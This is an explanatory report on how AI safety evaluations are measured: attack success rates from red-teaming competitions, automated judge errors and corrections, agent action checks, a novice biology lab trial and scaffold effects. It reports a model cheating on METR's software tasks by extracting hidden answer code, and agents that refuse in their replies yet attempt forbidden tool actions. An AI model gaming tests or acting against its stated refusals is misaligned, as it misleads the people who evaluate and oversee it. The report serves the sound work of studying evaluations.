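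The per-chat rates rank the models, but they also depend on who was attacking and why. Averaged over beginners and experts, attackers succeeded once per 68 chats against the Claude model and once per 15 against the Llama model. Five participants tied for first place with 924 distinct breaks each, which is about 95% of the 968 possible combinations if a distinct break means one behaviour on one model. The main ranking counted only distinct breaks, so participants had little reason to repeat an attack that worked, which probably lowered the per-chat rates.

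*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* also gives an average success rate of 12.7%, with 5.7% for attacks typed directly into the chat and 27.1% for instructions hidden in material the agent reads. The average is almost twice the highest per-chat rate for any model, so it cannot be the share of all chats in which an attack succeeded. It may instead give every scenario equal weight, regardless of how many people attempted it.

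Gray Swan and its partners then selected 4,700 successful attacks and replayed them on 19 models. With one query per behaviour, the attacks succeeded on 20% to 60% of behaviours, depending on the model. With ten queries, they succeeded on nearly all behaviours for most models. The one-query rate is far above the per-chat rates because the replay used only attacks that had already worked at least once. Someone citing the competition could therefore report a success rate for attacks on AI agents of 3.5%, 12.7%, 20% to 60%, or 100%.

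### Choosing what to count

The right unit depends on how an attacker would operate and what a single success would cost.

| Measure | When it fits | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Share of attempts that succeed | Each attempt reaches a new victim, or the attacker gets only one try | Unskilled or half-hearted attempts lower it |
| Share of goals met within K attempts | An attacker can retry at little cost | It can approach 100% for every system if K is large |
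| Worst case: the highest success rate on any goal or by any attacker | One success would be very serious | It depends on a few cases and on how hard the testers searched |
| Attempts or time until the first success | Every system eventually fails, and delay is useful | Some goals may remain unbroken when the test ends |

A criminal who plants the same hidden instruction in a million emails cares about the share of attempts that succeed, since even 0.5% would yield 5,000 hijacked assistants. Somebody seeking help with a weapon needs only one good answer and can keep asking until the provider closes the account. A best-of-K rate suits this second case, with K set to the number of attempts a real attacker could make. Testing only one attempt would underestimate the danger, while testing 10,000 would overestimate it if the provider normally blocks people after 20. Publishing the rate at several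 values of K, as the replay study did with 1, 10 and 100, lets readers choose the one that matches their situation.

Testers also need to define an attempt. The competition counted each chat as one attempt, and a chat can contain several messages. Counting each message instead would lower the success rate, even though the attackers achieved the same thing.

The number of attempts needed for the first success can separate systems that all reach a 100% attack success rate, but its average can mislead when attackers never meet some goals. Suppose model X fails on nine goals out of ten after 100 attempts each, and model Y fails on one goal after 20 attempts but withstands 1,000 attempts on each of the others. Averaging only over the goals that attackers met gives 100 attempts for X and 20 for Y, which makes the stronger model look weaker. Medical researchers face the same problem when some patients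 are still alive at the end of a trial. They record that each of these patients survived *at least* that long, rather than leaving them out. Testers can do the same by plotting the share of goals still unbroken after each number of attempts.

### Fixed and adaptive attackers

A fixed attacker works through a list of attacks prepared in advance, while an adaptive attacker watches how the system responds and then changes the attack to get around its defences.

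A fixed list of attacks takes few resources to run and gives every system the same test, so a change in the attacks cannot explain why a model's score improves from one version to the next. But a developer can train a model to resist the attacks on the list without making it much harder to attack in other ways. An old list can also make a model look far more robust than it is, as CAISI found when it helped develop new attacks against Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

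In the replay study, attacks worked best on the models that participants had designed them for, so a list developed on other models will tend to underestimate how vulnerable a new model is. Attacks from the list still broke Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini, neither of which had been in the competition. Attacks that had beaten the more robust models were the most likely to work elsewhere, which suggests that testers should build their lists from those. The organisers keep their own list private and plan to update it after future competitions.

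Adaptive attackers also break the assumption behind the best-of-K formula, because their chance of success changes as they learn. If $p_k$ is the chance of success on attempt $k$, given that all earlier attempts failed, the formula becomes

$$1 - \prod_{k=1}^{K}(1 - p_k).$$

If an attacker's chance of success starts at 1% and rises by one percentage point with each attempt, the chance of at least one success in ten attempts is about 43%. For an attacker who learns nothing and stays at 1%, it is 9.6%. Extrapolating from one-shot results can therefore badly underestimate a skilled attacker. It can also overestimate an unskilled one who keeps sending the same useless attack.

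Live tests are harder to repeat because the attackers improve. OpenAI's o3 joined the 2025 competition late, after participants had had weeks to find out what worked, and *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* warns that this may have inflated the success rate of attacks against it. Similar caution applies to Gray Swan's later contests on hidden instructions, which the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes as a recurring series that began in late 2025. If attacks succeed more often against a new model than they did against last season's, the new model may be weaker or the participants may have improved. Including one unchanged older model in every round would help distinguish between these explanations.

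Reports of adaptive tests need to state how many attempts the attackers had, how long they worked, what feedback they received and what they knew about the defences. Otherwise, "attackers failed to break the system" could mean that they tried for an afternoon or for three months.

### How reply length changes the score

Even after testers fix the number of attempts, a small detail of the scoring can change the result. *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024), which aimed to standardise jailbreak tests, found at least nine different evaluation procedures in earlier papers. Those papers did not standardise the maximum length of the model's output, and changing this limit alone moved the attack success rate by up to 30%.

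The judges in those tests searched each reply for set phrases that usually indicate a refusal. Success rates fell as replies got longer, probably because a longer reply has more room for one of the phrases. If a model gave harmful instructions and then added "I'm sorry, but please don't do this", the judge could count the reply as a refusal. Chouldechova and colleagues similarly argue that the fall more likely reflects the judge's errors, because extra text at the end of a harmful reply rarely makes it harmless.

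Mazeika and colleagues set the limit at 512 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word) and introduced a judge that was less sensitive to length. This makes results from their benchmark easier to compare with one another but does not make them comparable with results from papers that used a different limit.

### How to score a model that cheats

In some tests, the hardest question is whether to count a success that broke the rules. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, faced this question in June 2026 when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks. These were capability tests, not adversarial ones, but the same problem can arise in any simulated task with automated scoring.

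METR expresses its results as a time horizon. It first times people with suitable expertise on each task. The model then attempts the same tasks, and METR calculates how often it succeeds on each. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) reports that the time people need is a strong predictor of whether a model will succeed. As Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, explains, METR fits a logistic curve to the success rates and finds the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. One way to write the curve is

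$$\Pr(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}},$$

where $t$ is the time a person needs, $\beta$ controls how steeply success falls on longer tasks, and $h$ is the 50% time horizon. A model with a horizon of two hours should succeed about half the time on tasks that take a person two hours. The horizon does not measure how long the model itself works.

GPT-5.6 Sol often cheated in METR's evaluation before the model's release. METR (2026) defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same scaffold, the software that lets a model use tools and work through a task.

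METR calculated the horizon under three scoring rules:

| Treatment of runs with cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | More than 270 hours | None reported |

METR does not regard any of these figures as a robust measurement of the model's abilities.

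The horizon moved so much partly because METR had few long tasks. Only five of its 228 tasks would take a person 16 hours or more, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*. Lee (2026) points out in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that METR needs some tasks the model can do and others it can't to locate the 50% point. When the model can do most of the tasks, a handful of long ones determine where the curve falls, and reclassifying a few runs can shift the estimated horizon by days. Cheating was not the only source of uncertainty. Claude Opus 4.6 had an estimated horizon of 12 hours, with an interval of 5 to 66 hours.

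An invented example shows what each rule assumes. A model makes 20 runs at a set of long tasks. It succeeds honestly in five runs, fails honestly in five and cheats in ten. Counting the cheating runs as failures gives a success rate of 25%, and counting them as successes gives 75%. Discarding them gives 50%, the same rate as if the model had succeeded honestly in half of them.

Counting cheating as failure measures how much work the model will complete within the rules if it behaves as it did in the test. This may underestimate the model's ability, since a model that took a shortcut might have managed without one. Counting cheating as success measures how often the model can pass by any means. That could matter to a company that pays for automatically checked work, but the score mixes skill at programming with skill at exploiting the test.

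Discarding the runs in which the model cheated is meant to measure its honest ability, but the remaining runs may not be typical. If the model cheats mostly on tasks that are too hard for it, discarding those runs removes its likely failures and makes it look more able. In this evaluation, it also left METR with no data on several informative long tasks, which is why the interval reaches 11,400 hours.

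METR had its standard rule before it tested this model, so it at least didn't choose the rule after seeing the results. METR still declined to rely on the 11.3-hour figure. Based on benchmark scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend in AI capabilities, it judged that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far beyond other leading models.

METR has since published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). It adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises reporting by MIT Technology Review. Longer tasks should make the horizon depend less on a few runs, but testers will still have to decide how to score cheating. In one open-ended task, models designed new AI evaluations, and the METR researchers who scored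 them found none useful. Human scoring makes it harder for a model to pass by exploiting a scoring program, but it is slow and depends on the scorers' judgement.

The 50% threshold is also a choice. METR publishes 80% horizons too, which Witkin notes are much shorter. A business that needs reliable work might prefer the 80% figure. Someone who can check the results and try again may need less reliability, because two independent attempts at 50% each give a 75% chance of at least one success. This works only if the chance is 50% on each task. Retrying doesn't help if the model always solves half the tasks of a given length and never solves the rest.

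When the question is whether a model follows rules, cheating is the outcome to measure, and the time horizon is secondary. But the cheating rate includes only the cheating that testers detect, and METR believes that the scaffold's prompts and the exact wording of the tasks can affect the rate. If the rate falls after testers reword the instructions, the reason might be only that the old wording encouraged cheating.

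## How do the judge's errors change the result?

Every success rate, like METR's count of cheating, depends on what the judge recorded. The rate can be wrong if the judge misses a real success or records one that didn't happen.

### From the true rate to the measured rate

A judge's true-positive rate (TPR) is the share of real successes it records as successes, and its false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of real failures it records as successes. Suppose testers collect 1,000 replies, 200 of them harmful, and use a judge with a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 5%. The judge flags 180 of the harmful replies and 40 of the 800 harmless ones. The measured rate is 22%, close to the true 20%, but only because the 20 misses offset half of the 40 false alarms.

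More generally, let $\alpha$ be the true success rate. Real successes make up a share $\alpha$ of the replies and add $\text{TPR} \times \alpha$ to the measured rate. Real failures make up the other $1 - \alpha$ and add $\text{FPR} \times (1 - \alpha)$. The expected ASR, meaning its average over many repetitions of the test, is therefore

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{ASR}] = \text{TPR} \times \alpha + \text{FPR} \times (1 - \alpha).$$

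If a model never complies, the expected ASR equals the judge's FPR. If it always complies, the expected ASR equals the TPR.

Chouldechova and colleagues use this formula to show how a judge can make two equally vulnerable systems look different. In their example, both systems have a true success rate of 50%. On system A, the judge has a TPR of 76% and an FPR of 16%, so the expected ASR is 0.76 × 0.5 + 0.16 × 0.5 = 46%. On system B, the TPR is 90% and the FPR is 30%, so the expected ASR is 60%. The judge's overall accuracy is 80% on both systems, so reporting it wouldn't reveal the problem. Chouldechova and colleagues also cite a real case in which two judges often mistook a safe behaviour of Claude 2.1 for a harmful one, a mistake they rarely made with other models.

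A judge with a very low TPR can produce a near-null result. If it flags 6% of successes and no failures, a true success rate of 20% becomes a measured rate of 1.2%. Every success it records is real, so testers who checked only the flagged replies would find no errors.

When harm is rare, false alarms are a larger problem than missed harms. Suppose 0.1% of replies are harmful, and the judge flags 90% of harmful replies and 2% of harmless ones. Out of 100,000 replies, 100 are harmful and the judge flags 90 of them, but it also flags 1,998 of the 99,900 harmless ones. The measured rate is about 2.1%, roughly 21 times the true rate, and about 4% of the flagged replies are harmful.

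False alarms also accumulate over repeated attempts. If testers count a goal as met when the judge flags at least one of 50 replies, a judge with an FPR of 2% will record success on about 64% of goals against a model that never complies. This assumes the judge's errors are independent, which they may not be if the replies are similar. A judge that is good enough for a one-shot test may therefore be unusable for a best-of-50 test.

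### How often automated judges are wrong

*How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (Gao, 2026) compared four automated judges with human labels on 596 replies. Each human label was the majority vote of three people on whether the reply was harmful. One judge was HarmBench's classifier, a model trained for this task. The other three were small general-purpose chat models, which Gao asked whether each reply complied with the harmful request.

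Gao reports each judge's recall (the TPR) and precision (the share of flagged replies that are harmful). These figures imply that 270 of the replies (45%) were harmful, as well as the false-positive rates and measured success rates below.

| Judge | TPR | FPR | Measured success rate (true rate 45%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 97% | 16% | 53% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 65% | 13% | 36% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 17% | 1% | 8% |
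| Qwen2.5-3B | 6% | 1% | 3% |

So the same replies could produce a success rate of 3% or 53%, depending on the judge. The results are weak evidence of how larger models would perform. Gao also did not tune the instructions, which may explain some of the missed harm. The replies came from the set that HarmBench's developers used to validate their classifier, so the replies may favour that classifier.

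*AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) used a more elaborate judge, which did better. GPT-5.4-mini scored each reply on compliance, relevance to the attacker's goal, and how much of a checklist of harmful content it contained. A reply counted as a success only if it passed all three thresholds. Against human labels on 600 jailbreak attempts, this judge had an FPR of 2.3% but missed 23.6% of real successes. The three-threshold rule probably contributed to both the low FPR and the high miss rate, since each added condition removes some false alarms and some real successes.

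The share of successes the judge missed ranged from 11.4% for cyberattacks to 33% for biology. Timm and colleagues call a jailbreak universal only if it succeeds on more than 75% of the goals in a domain. If the judge missed a third of every jailbreak's successes in biology, a jailbreak that worked on every goal would score about 67% and not count as universal. The miss rate can't be that uniform, because the team found ten universal biology jailbreaks for Grok 4.3. Still, the judge's errors probably make the 75% threshold harder to reach in biology than in cybersecurity, even for jailbreaks that work equally well in both.

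The published error rates may also be slightly too low. After the first comparison, the team re-examined only the cases where the judge and the human label disagreed. That review could correct human mistakes that had been counted as judge errors, but it could not find cases where both were wrong.

### When a judge's error rates change

An audit of a judge on one set of replies may not apply to another set. *Know Thy Judge* (Eiras, Zemour and colleagues, 2025) tested four safety classifiers on 100 replies, half of them harmful. The classifiers missed between 2% and 50% of the harmful ones. A language model then rewrote all the replies in three other styles, and new human labels agreed almost perfectly with the old ones.

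HarmBench's classifier missed 36% of the harmful replies in one of these styles, up from 12% in the original style, while its FPR fell from 22% to 14%. If the true success rate were 20%, these changes would lower the expected ASR from about 35% to 24%, even though only the writing style had changed. The size of the effect is uncertain because the rise from 12% to 36% represents only 12 replies, and another classifier, LLaMA Guard, did not miss more harmful replies in any of the new styles than in the original.

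Schwinn and colleagues (2026), in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, looked at how attacks themselves affect judges. They ran five kinds of attack on four open models, using 100 of HarmBench's requests, and passed the replies through a judge based on StrongREJECT. People then labelled 6,642 of the replies that this judge had flagged as harmful. They rated only 1,437 of them, or 22%, as harmful. (The paper gives the right counts but attaches the two percentages to the wrong groups.)

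The researchers then tested four other judges on 2,746 of these replies, chosen so that half were harmful, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. Several judges did little better than guessing, and their accuracy depended on the combination of attack and model. When the request contained no jailbreak, HarmBench's classifier correctly classified 45% of the replies from Llama 3.1 8B and 58% of those from a larger Gemma model. Combining judges did not solve the problem, because on some requests nearly all of them were wrong.

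The same classifier was 90% accurate in Gao's audit, and the selection of replies probably explains much of the difference. Schwinn and colleagues had people label only replies that the StrongREJECT judge had already flagged, which removed most of the obvious refusals that any judge would get right. Near-chance accuracy on the remaining replies therefore does not mean near-chance accuracy across a whole test. These hard cases still have a large effect on a success rate, because a test records a success only when its judge flags a reply. Schwinn's audit also can't be used to estimate how much harm the StrongREJECT judge missed, since nobody labelled the replies it passed as safe.

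The judge's errors can change which attack looks best. In one comparison by Schwinn and colleagues, an attack that samples many replies had the highest measured success rate before they adjusted for false alarms and the lowest afterward.

### Correcting the measured rate

If testers know the judge's error rates, they can rearrange the formula to recover the true rate:

$$\alpha = \frac{\text{ASR} - \text{FPR}}{\text{TPR} - \text{FPR}}.$$

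In the earlier example, this gives (46 − 16) / (76 − 16) = 50% for system A and (60 − 30) / (90 − 30) = 50% for system B. Rogan and Gladen published the correction in 1978 for medical screening tests, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) applies it to language model judges. Testers estimate the TPR and FPR by having people label a sample of replies, called a calibration set, and comparing the judge's verdicts with those labels.

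Gao, like Schwinn and colleagues, uses a simpler correction, multiplying the measured rate by the judge's precision. This removes false alarms but does not add back the successes the judge missed, so the result estimates $\text{TPR} \times \alpha$ rather than $\alpha$. For HarmBench's classifier in Gao's audit, the correction gives 44%, close to the true 45%. For the weakest chat model, it lowers a measured rate of 3%, which was already far too low. Gao acknowledges that the correction does not fix low recall.

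The full correction fails when the TPR and FPR are equal. The judge then flags the same share of harmful and harmless replies, so its verdicts contain no information and the formula divides by zero. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) explicitly excludes this case. The correction also magnifies errors when the two rates are close. If the TPR exceeds the FPR by only 10 percentage points, an error of one point in the measured rate becomes an error of ten points in the corrected rate.

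The correction can also make a comparison worse if the error rates differ between systems or attacks. Suppose the testers in the example had pooled replies from A and B to estimate one set of error rates, and got a TPR of 83% and an FPR of 23%. The corrected rates would be 38% for A and 62% for B, and the false gap would grow from 14 points to 23.

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found an even worse case with real data. He compared the accuracy of Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B on biology exam questions with known answers. Gemma's true accuracy was 4.8 points higher. The table shows Gemma's estimated lead when Mistral Large was the judge.

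| Method | Gemma's estimated lead | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's raw verdicts | −12.7 points | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Correction with shared error rates | −33.0 points | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Correction with separate error rates for each model | −0.2 points | −63.5 to +52.8 |

The raw verdicts put the wrong model ahead. Correcting both models with the same error rates more than doubled the mistake, and zero was still well outside the confidence interval. Estimating the error rates separately for each model removed the false certainty but left an interval too wide to be useful. The judge marked Gemma's answers very poorly, with a TPR only about 9 points above its FPR, compared with 38 points for Qwen.

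Fiedler also tried PPI++, a method that starts from the accuracy in the human-labelled sample and refines it with the judge's verdicts. If the judge is poor, the method relies mostly on the human labels. PPI++ correctly put Gemma ahead but overestimated its lead at about 15 points. Fiedler's data were exam answers rather than replies to attacks, but the audits of jailbreak judges suggest that their error rates also differ between models. Fiedler advises testers to measure the gap between TPR and FPR separately for each model, and to make weaker claims when the gap is small or differs between models.

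Small calibration sets add uncertainty, especially when the measured rate is low. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), a study of AI-written peer reviews, used the correction for a judge that classified 65,704 pairs of review items as similar or not. On a calibration set of 164 pairs, the judge caught 61 of 70 similar pairs and wrongly flagged 3 of 94 dissimilar ones. The estimated FPR is 3.2%, but three errors in 94 are consistent with a true FPR from below 1% to about 9%. The study includes this uncertainty in its confidence intervals, but it must still assume the error rates were the same across all 65,704 pairs.

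Suppose a jailbreak judge had the same calibration results and measured an ASR of 5%. The corrected rate would be about 2%, but the true rate could be close to 5%, or every recorded success could be a false alarm. If the measured rate were 2%, the formula would give a negative rate, which is impossible. Testers in this position may do better to have people check every flagged reply. In the example with 100,000 replies, they would read 2,088 and find 90 harmful ones, but would still miss the ten that the judge had not flagged.

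### Judging what agents do

Agents are harder to judge because the judge has to follow a series of actions as well as read a reply. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports a test conducted by government bodies from eight countries and the European Commission. The test covered fraud and leaks of sensitive information in nine languages, with 156 tasks per language. Two models acted as agents, and two others judged the complete record of each run. Human annotators labelled the same records.

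The larger judge's pass-or-fail decision differed from the annotators' on 15% to 36% of tasks, depending on the language. The smaller judge's differed on 23% to 41%. Disagreement was usually highest in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. The judges tended to be more lenient than the annotators, although both were stricter than the annotators in Mandarin.

Judges and annotators sometimes disagreed about whether the task itself was malicious. In one case, the user asked the agent to move money from stolen accounts to a personal one, and the judges classified the request as benign. Other disagreements were about partial compliance. When an agent began a malicious task and then stopped to ask a question, annotators marked the run as a failure, but some judges passed it because the agent had not finished. In another case, a judge noted that the agent had started the task but still labelled the run an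 outright refusal.

Some of these disagreements may not be errors by the judge. Annotators sometimes differed over whether an action was harmful, and each agent attempted each task only once. A disagreement rate also doesn't separate missed failures from false alarms, so testers can't use it to correct the agents' scores.

Seah and colleagues based their main results on human labels, but South Korea's team used the two model judges in a side experiment on model size. Larger models generally behaved more safely, but one did worse on fraud than its smaller version. The team couldn't tell whether the larger model was less safe or the judges had mislabelled some runs. The judges' original instructions asked them to decide whether each task was malicious, which the testers already knew. France's team changed the instructions to try to remove this source of error.

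### Words, actions and results

When testing agents, testers can often use a program instead of asking a judge to interpret text. The program can check the actions the agent attempted, or compare the final state of the simulated environment (its files, messages or account balances) with the expected state. Whether it checks actions or the final state affects which failures the test records, as three invented cases show.

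| What happens | Judge reads only the final reply | Program checks attempted actions | Program checks the final state |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent says it refuses, but sends the customer file anyway | No success | Success | Success |
| The agent tries to send the file, a safeguard blocks it, and the agent then apologises | No success | Success | No success |
| The agent reads a private record it is allowed to open and reveals it to the wrong person in its reply | Success | No success | No success |

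The first case happens in practice. *Mind the GAP* (Cartagena and Teixeira, 2026) tested six models with simulated tools in areas such as finance and pharmaceuticals, producing 17,420 usable runs. One program searched each final reply for refusal phrases, and another checked whether the agent had attempted a forbidden action. All six models sometimes refused in the reply but attempted the forbidden action in the same run. This happened 219 times even when the instructions told the agent to check that each action was authorised. A judge reading only the replies would have counted those runs as safe.

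Reading only replies can also hide differences between models. *Behavior Beyond Text* (2026) reports that Qwen3-14B refused 75% of harmful requests in chat. When the model had tools, it acted unsafely on 52% of the requests it had refused. Command-R-7B refused about as often in chat but contradicted its refusals at about a fifth of the rate. *Before Retrieval Begins* (2026) also found that other open models sometimes made tool calls while refusing.

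Checking attempted actions measures the model's behavior, while checking the final state measures the whole system, including its safeguards. Cartagena and Teixeira found that blocking forbidden actions did not detectably reduce how often models attempted them. A check of the final state would show that the system prevented harm, but a check of attempts would show that the model itself was no safer. Attempts matter more if somebody might deploy the model without the safeguard, while the final state is a better measure of the protected product.

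Programs that check actions or states make errors too. They can miss harm that their designers did not anticipate, such as a leak through an unexpected channel or a series of actions that are each harmless alone. They can also raise false alarms. Cartagena and Teixeira used rules that forbade almost any use of a tool described as holding sensitive data, so they included legitimate requests to measure how often the rules flagged acceptable behaviour. The final state may also be clean only because the agent was incompetent. In the joint exercise, agents failed to complete about 30% of the harmless tasks in English.

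A program's main advantage is that it applies the same rule to every system, regardless of writing style, and testers can inspect the rule when they doubt a result. Programs suit harms that leave a definite trace, such as a payment or a deleted file. Deciding whether a message is deceptive, or whether an agent should have asked for permission, still requires judgement. *BLINDSPOT* (2026), a benchmark for agents that use tools over many steps, combines the two methods. Programs first check the agent's behaviour against written policies and permissions. When those checks can't settle whether a refusal was justified, a model judge decides. For unsafe actions, the judge can also answer "ambiguous", so uncertain cases stay visible and aren't counted as successes or failures.

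## When does a result come from the measure and not the system?

A result can mislead even if the judging is perfect, because testers may have set the threshold for success so high that almost nobody meets it, or asked the questions in a form that changes the answers. In a 2026 trial of whether AI helps novices with laboratory biology, so few people completed the main task that any help was hard to detect. In another 2026 study, which compared ways of deploying language models, an apparent loss of safety arose partly because the software dropped some multiple-choice options.

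The researchers had pre-registered both studies, publishing their hypotheses and main outcomes before collecting data. Pre-registration stops researchers from picking whichever outcome looks best afterwards, but it doesn't ensure that the chosen outcome can detect anything.

### A laboratory trial with novices

Most tests of whether a language model could help an unskilled person make a biological weapon rely on written questions. For *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) instead recruited 153 novices, mostly undergraduates, to work in a real laboratory. They randomly assigned 76 of them to use the internet with AI tools blocked. The other 77 could use the internet and the leading mid-2025 models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers switched off.

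Over eight weeks, each participant worked alone on five tasks that together model building a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus was harmless. Staff gave no technical guidance because the participants represented people without expert help. The assessors did not know which group had produced each sample.

The primary outcome was completing the three core tasks of cell culture, molecular cloning and virus production. Four of the 77 participants with language models completed all three (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 with only the internet (6.6%). The ratio was 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are consistent with the models either cutting the success rate by about three quarters or more than doubling it.

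### Almost everyone scored zero

Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% with the internet and 40.4% with language models, or about 45 completions, but got nine. Subject experts and experienced forecasters, surveyed separately, were also too optimistic, predicting 12% and 27%. The plan was furthest off on molecular cloning, where the researchers assumed that 58.5% of the internet group would succeed and about 18% did.

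The primary outcome in Hong and colleagues' study had a floor effect, with 144 of the 153 participants scoring zero. Someone who never started a task got the same score as someone who failed at the last stage. The internet group had only five completions, so the other group would have needed at least 13 for the difference to be statistically significant under the test they used.

They calculated that, at the success rate they observed in the internet group, the trial had about a 36% chance of detecting an odds ratio of 2 and a 73% chance of detecting an odds ratio of 3. (The odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so doubling them here would raise the success rate from 6.6% to about 12%.) The effect they had originally assumed corresponds to an odds ratio of about 2.9. The null result is therefore fair evidence that the models did not help that much, but weak evidence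 that they did not double the odds.

Measuring partial progress can recover some of the lost information. Suppose a task has five stages, and a person has a 50% chance of passing each one without AI and a 60% chance with it. The share of people who finish rises from 3% to 8% with AI, which is typically 2 completions against 6 in groups of 76. A one-sided test on completions would detect this difference about a third of the time. The average number of stages passed rises from 0.97 to 1.38, and a test on those averages would detect the difference a little more than half the time. That is still far below the 90% chance of detection that Hong and colleagues had planned for.

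### Evidence of partial progress

Hong and colleagues had pre-registered two other sets of outcomes: success at each task and an intermediate milestone within each task. The table gives the results for the four main tasks. The success rates follow from the differences and ratios they report.

| Task | Milestone, internet only | Milestone, with models | Success, internet only | Success, with models |
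|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cell culture | 64.5% | 75.3% | 55.3% | 68.8% |
| Molecular cloning | 23.7% | 28.6% | 18.4% | 15.6% |
| Virus production | 13.2% | 13.0% | 11.8% | 18.2% |
| RNA measurement | 9.2% | 18.2% | 6.6% | 10.4% |

The group with models was ahead in six of the eight comparisons, but none of the differences was statistically significant. The closest was success at cell culture, with a one-sided p-value of 0.059. That difference was significant among the 128 people who attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions (79.7% against 62.5%), but because they were selected by attendance after random assignment, the two groups may no longer have been comparable. Participants with models also succeeded at cell culture about six days sooner.

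The other evidence comes from analyses that Hong and colleagues designed later. They divided the four tasks into 22 steps and counted how many people completed each one. The group with models was ahead on every step except full success at cloning.

Results at the 22 steps are linked, because anyone who reaches a late step has passed the earlier ones and the same people attempted all four tasks. An early lead therefore tends to persist, so a lead at 21 or more steps is more likely to arise by chance than it would be if each step were a separate coin toss, when it would occur about once in 180,000 trials. A statistical model that accounts for the order of the steps gave a probability between 81% and 96%, depending on the task, that access to language models helped people get further. This is moderate evidence that access helped, much weaker than a lead at 21 of 22 steps suggests.

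The choice of steps also affects the result. A participant can complete some steps just by reporting that they have started a task or by requesting materials, even the wrong ones. In cloning, participants with models made their first request sooner but asked for the correct materials at about the same rate as the others. In virus production, the step analysis used a 5% threshold for a measurement, while the pre-registered milestone required 25%. The group with models led at 5% and was level with the other group at 25%.

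A second later analysis pooled all five tasks so that results from the easier tasks could inform the estimates for the harder ones. It estimated that language models would make success 1.42 times as likely (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62) on a typical task, meaning a hypothetical one that nobody in the trial attempted. For the core sequence, the estimate was 1.32 (0.69 to 2.35). Both intervals include no effect as well as a doubling in the likelihood of success.

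### Did the models help?

One reading of the trial is that the models helped, but the primary outcome was too hard to show it. With the models, participants got further on most tasks, started sooner and needed fewer attempts at cell culture. Eight weeks of four-hour sessions is an arbitrary limit, and a determined person could keep going for a year. Someone who has reached a late stage is probably closer to finishing than someone who never worked out how to begin, and could also pay an expert to do the rest.

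The opposing argument is that an unfinished virus cannot infect anyone, so progress towards one is only a surrogate for harm. In this trial, more progress did not come with more completions, as we would expect if the models helped only with the easier stages. Suppose 60% of people pass one stage and 10% of those pass the next. If AI raises the first figure to 80% but does not change the second, completions rise only from 6% to 8%. Cloning may have been a bottleneck of this kind, because models often gave participants incorrect sequences and reagents, and the group with models did slightly worse at it.

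Very few novices in the trial finished the whole sequence within eight weeks, with or without these models. Completions differed by only one person between the groups, so the trial can't establish whether the models made finishing somewhat more likely. The evidence for faster progress is best for cell culture, where success was common enough to compare. It would be wrong to describe the trial as evidence that AI gives novices no help, or to cite the 1.42 as if the trial had established a 42% increase.

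The null result may also partly reflect how people used the models. Usage ranged from almost nothing to 1.4 million tokens, and 40% of the group never uploaded an image. Heavier users did not do significantly better at cell culture, so more use alone might not have helped. Participants with better prompting skills, however, might have got more out of the same models. Hong and colleagues warn against using the results as an estimate of worst-case risk. The models date from mid-2025, and the trial did not cover obtaining materials or setting up a laboratory.

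### A scaffold that seemed to make models less safe

A floor effect can hide a difference, but the format of a question can create one. Companies usually deploy a model inside a scaffold, but most safety benchmarks test the model alone. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) examined whether scores for the bare model still hold inside a scaffold.

Gringras gave six models from early 2026, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2, the same questions directly and through three scaffolds. The questions came from four benchmarks covering social bias, common misconceptions, sycophancy (agreeing with whatever opinion the user has expressed) and whether a model refuses harmful requests without also refusing harmless ones. He collected 62,808 responses and analysed 60,112 of them. The excluded responses included 2,000 that came from the wrong version of Gemini.

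The model gave safe responses to 75.9% of the questions when it answered them directly. One scaffold let the model reason in a loop with simple tools, and another added a second copy of the model as a critic. Each lowered the rate by 0.8 points, and Gringras had declared in advance that differences within two points were too small to matter. The third scaffold, map-reduce, lowered the rate by 7.3 points, or about one extra unsafe answer for every 14 questions. With so many responses, chance could not explain a drop of that size.

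Map-reduce splits a question into sub-questions, sends each one to a separate model call (a worker), and uses a final call to combine the answers. Three of the four benchmarks are multiple-choice. Gringras checked what each call had received in 150 runs. Answer options appeared in 75 of the original inputs, but in at most five of the inputs at any worker's position. The workers were therefore answering open questions, and the final call, which saw the options, had to turn their answers into a choice.

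To test whether the missing options mattered, Gringras added them to every worker's prompt and ran 200 of the bias and misconception questions on five models.

| Model | Safe answers out of 200, asked directly | With map-reduce | With map-reduce and options restored | Share of the loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 189 | 157 | 186 | 91% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 162 | 101 | 141 | 66% |
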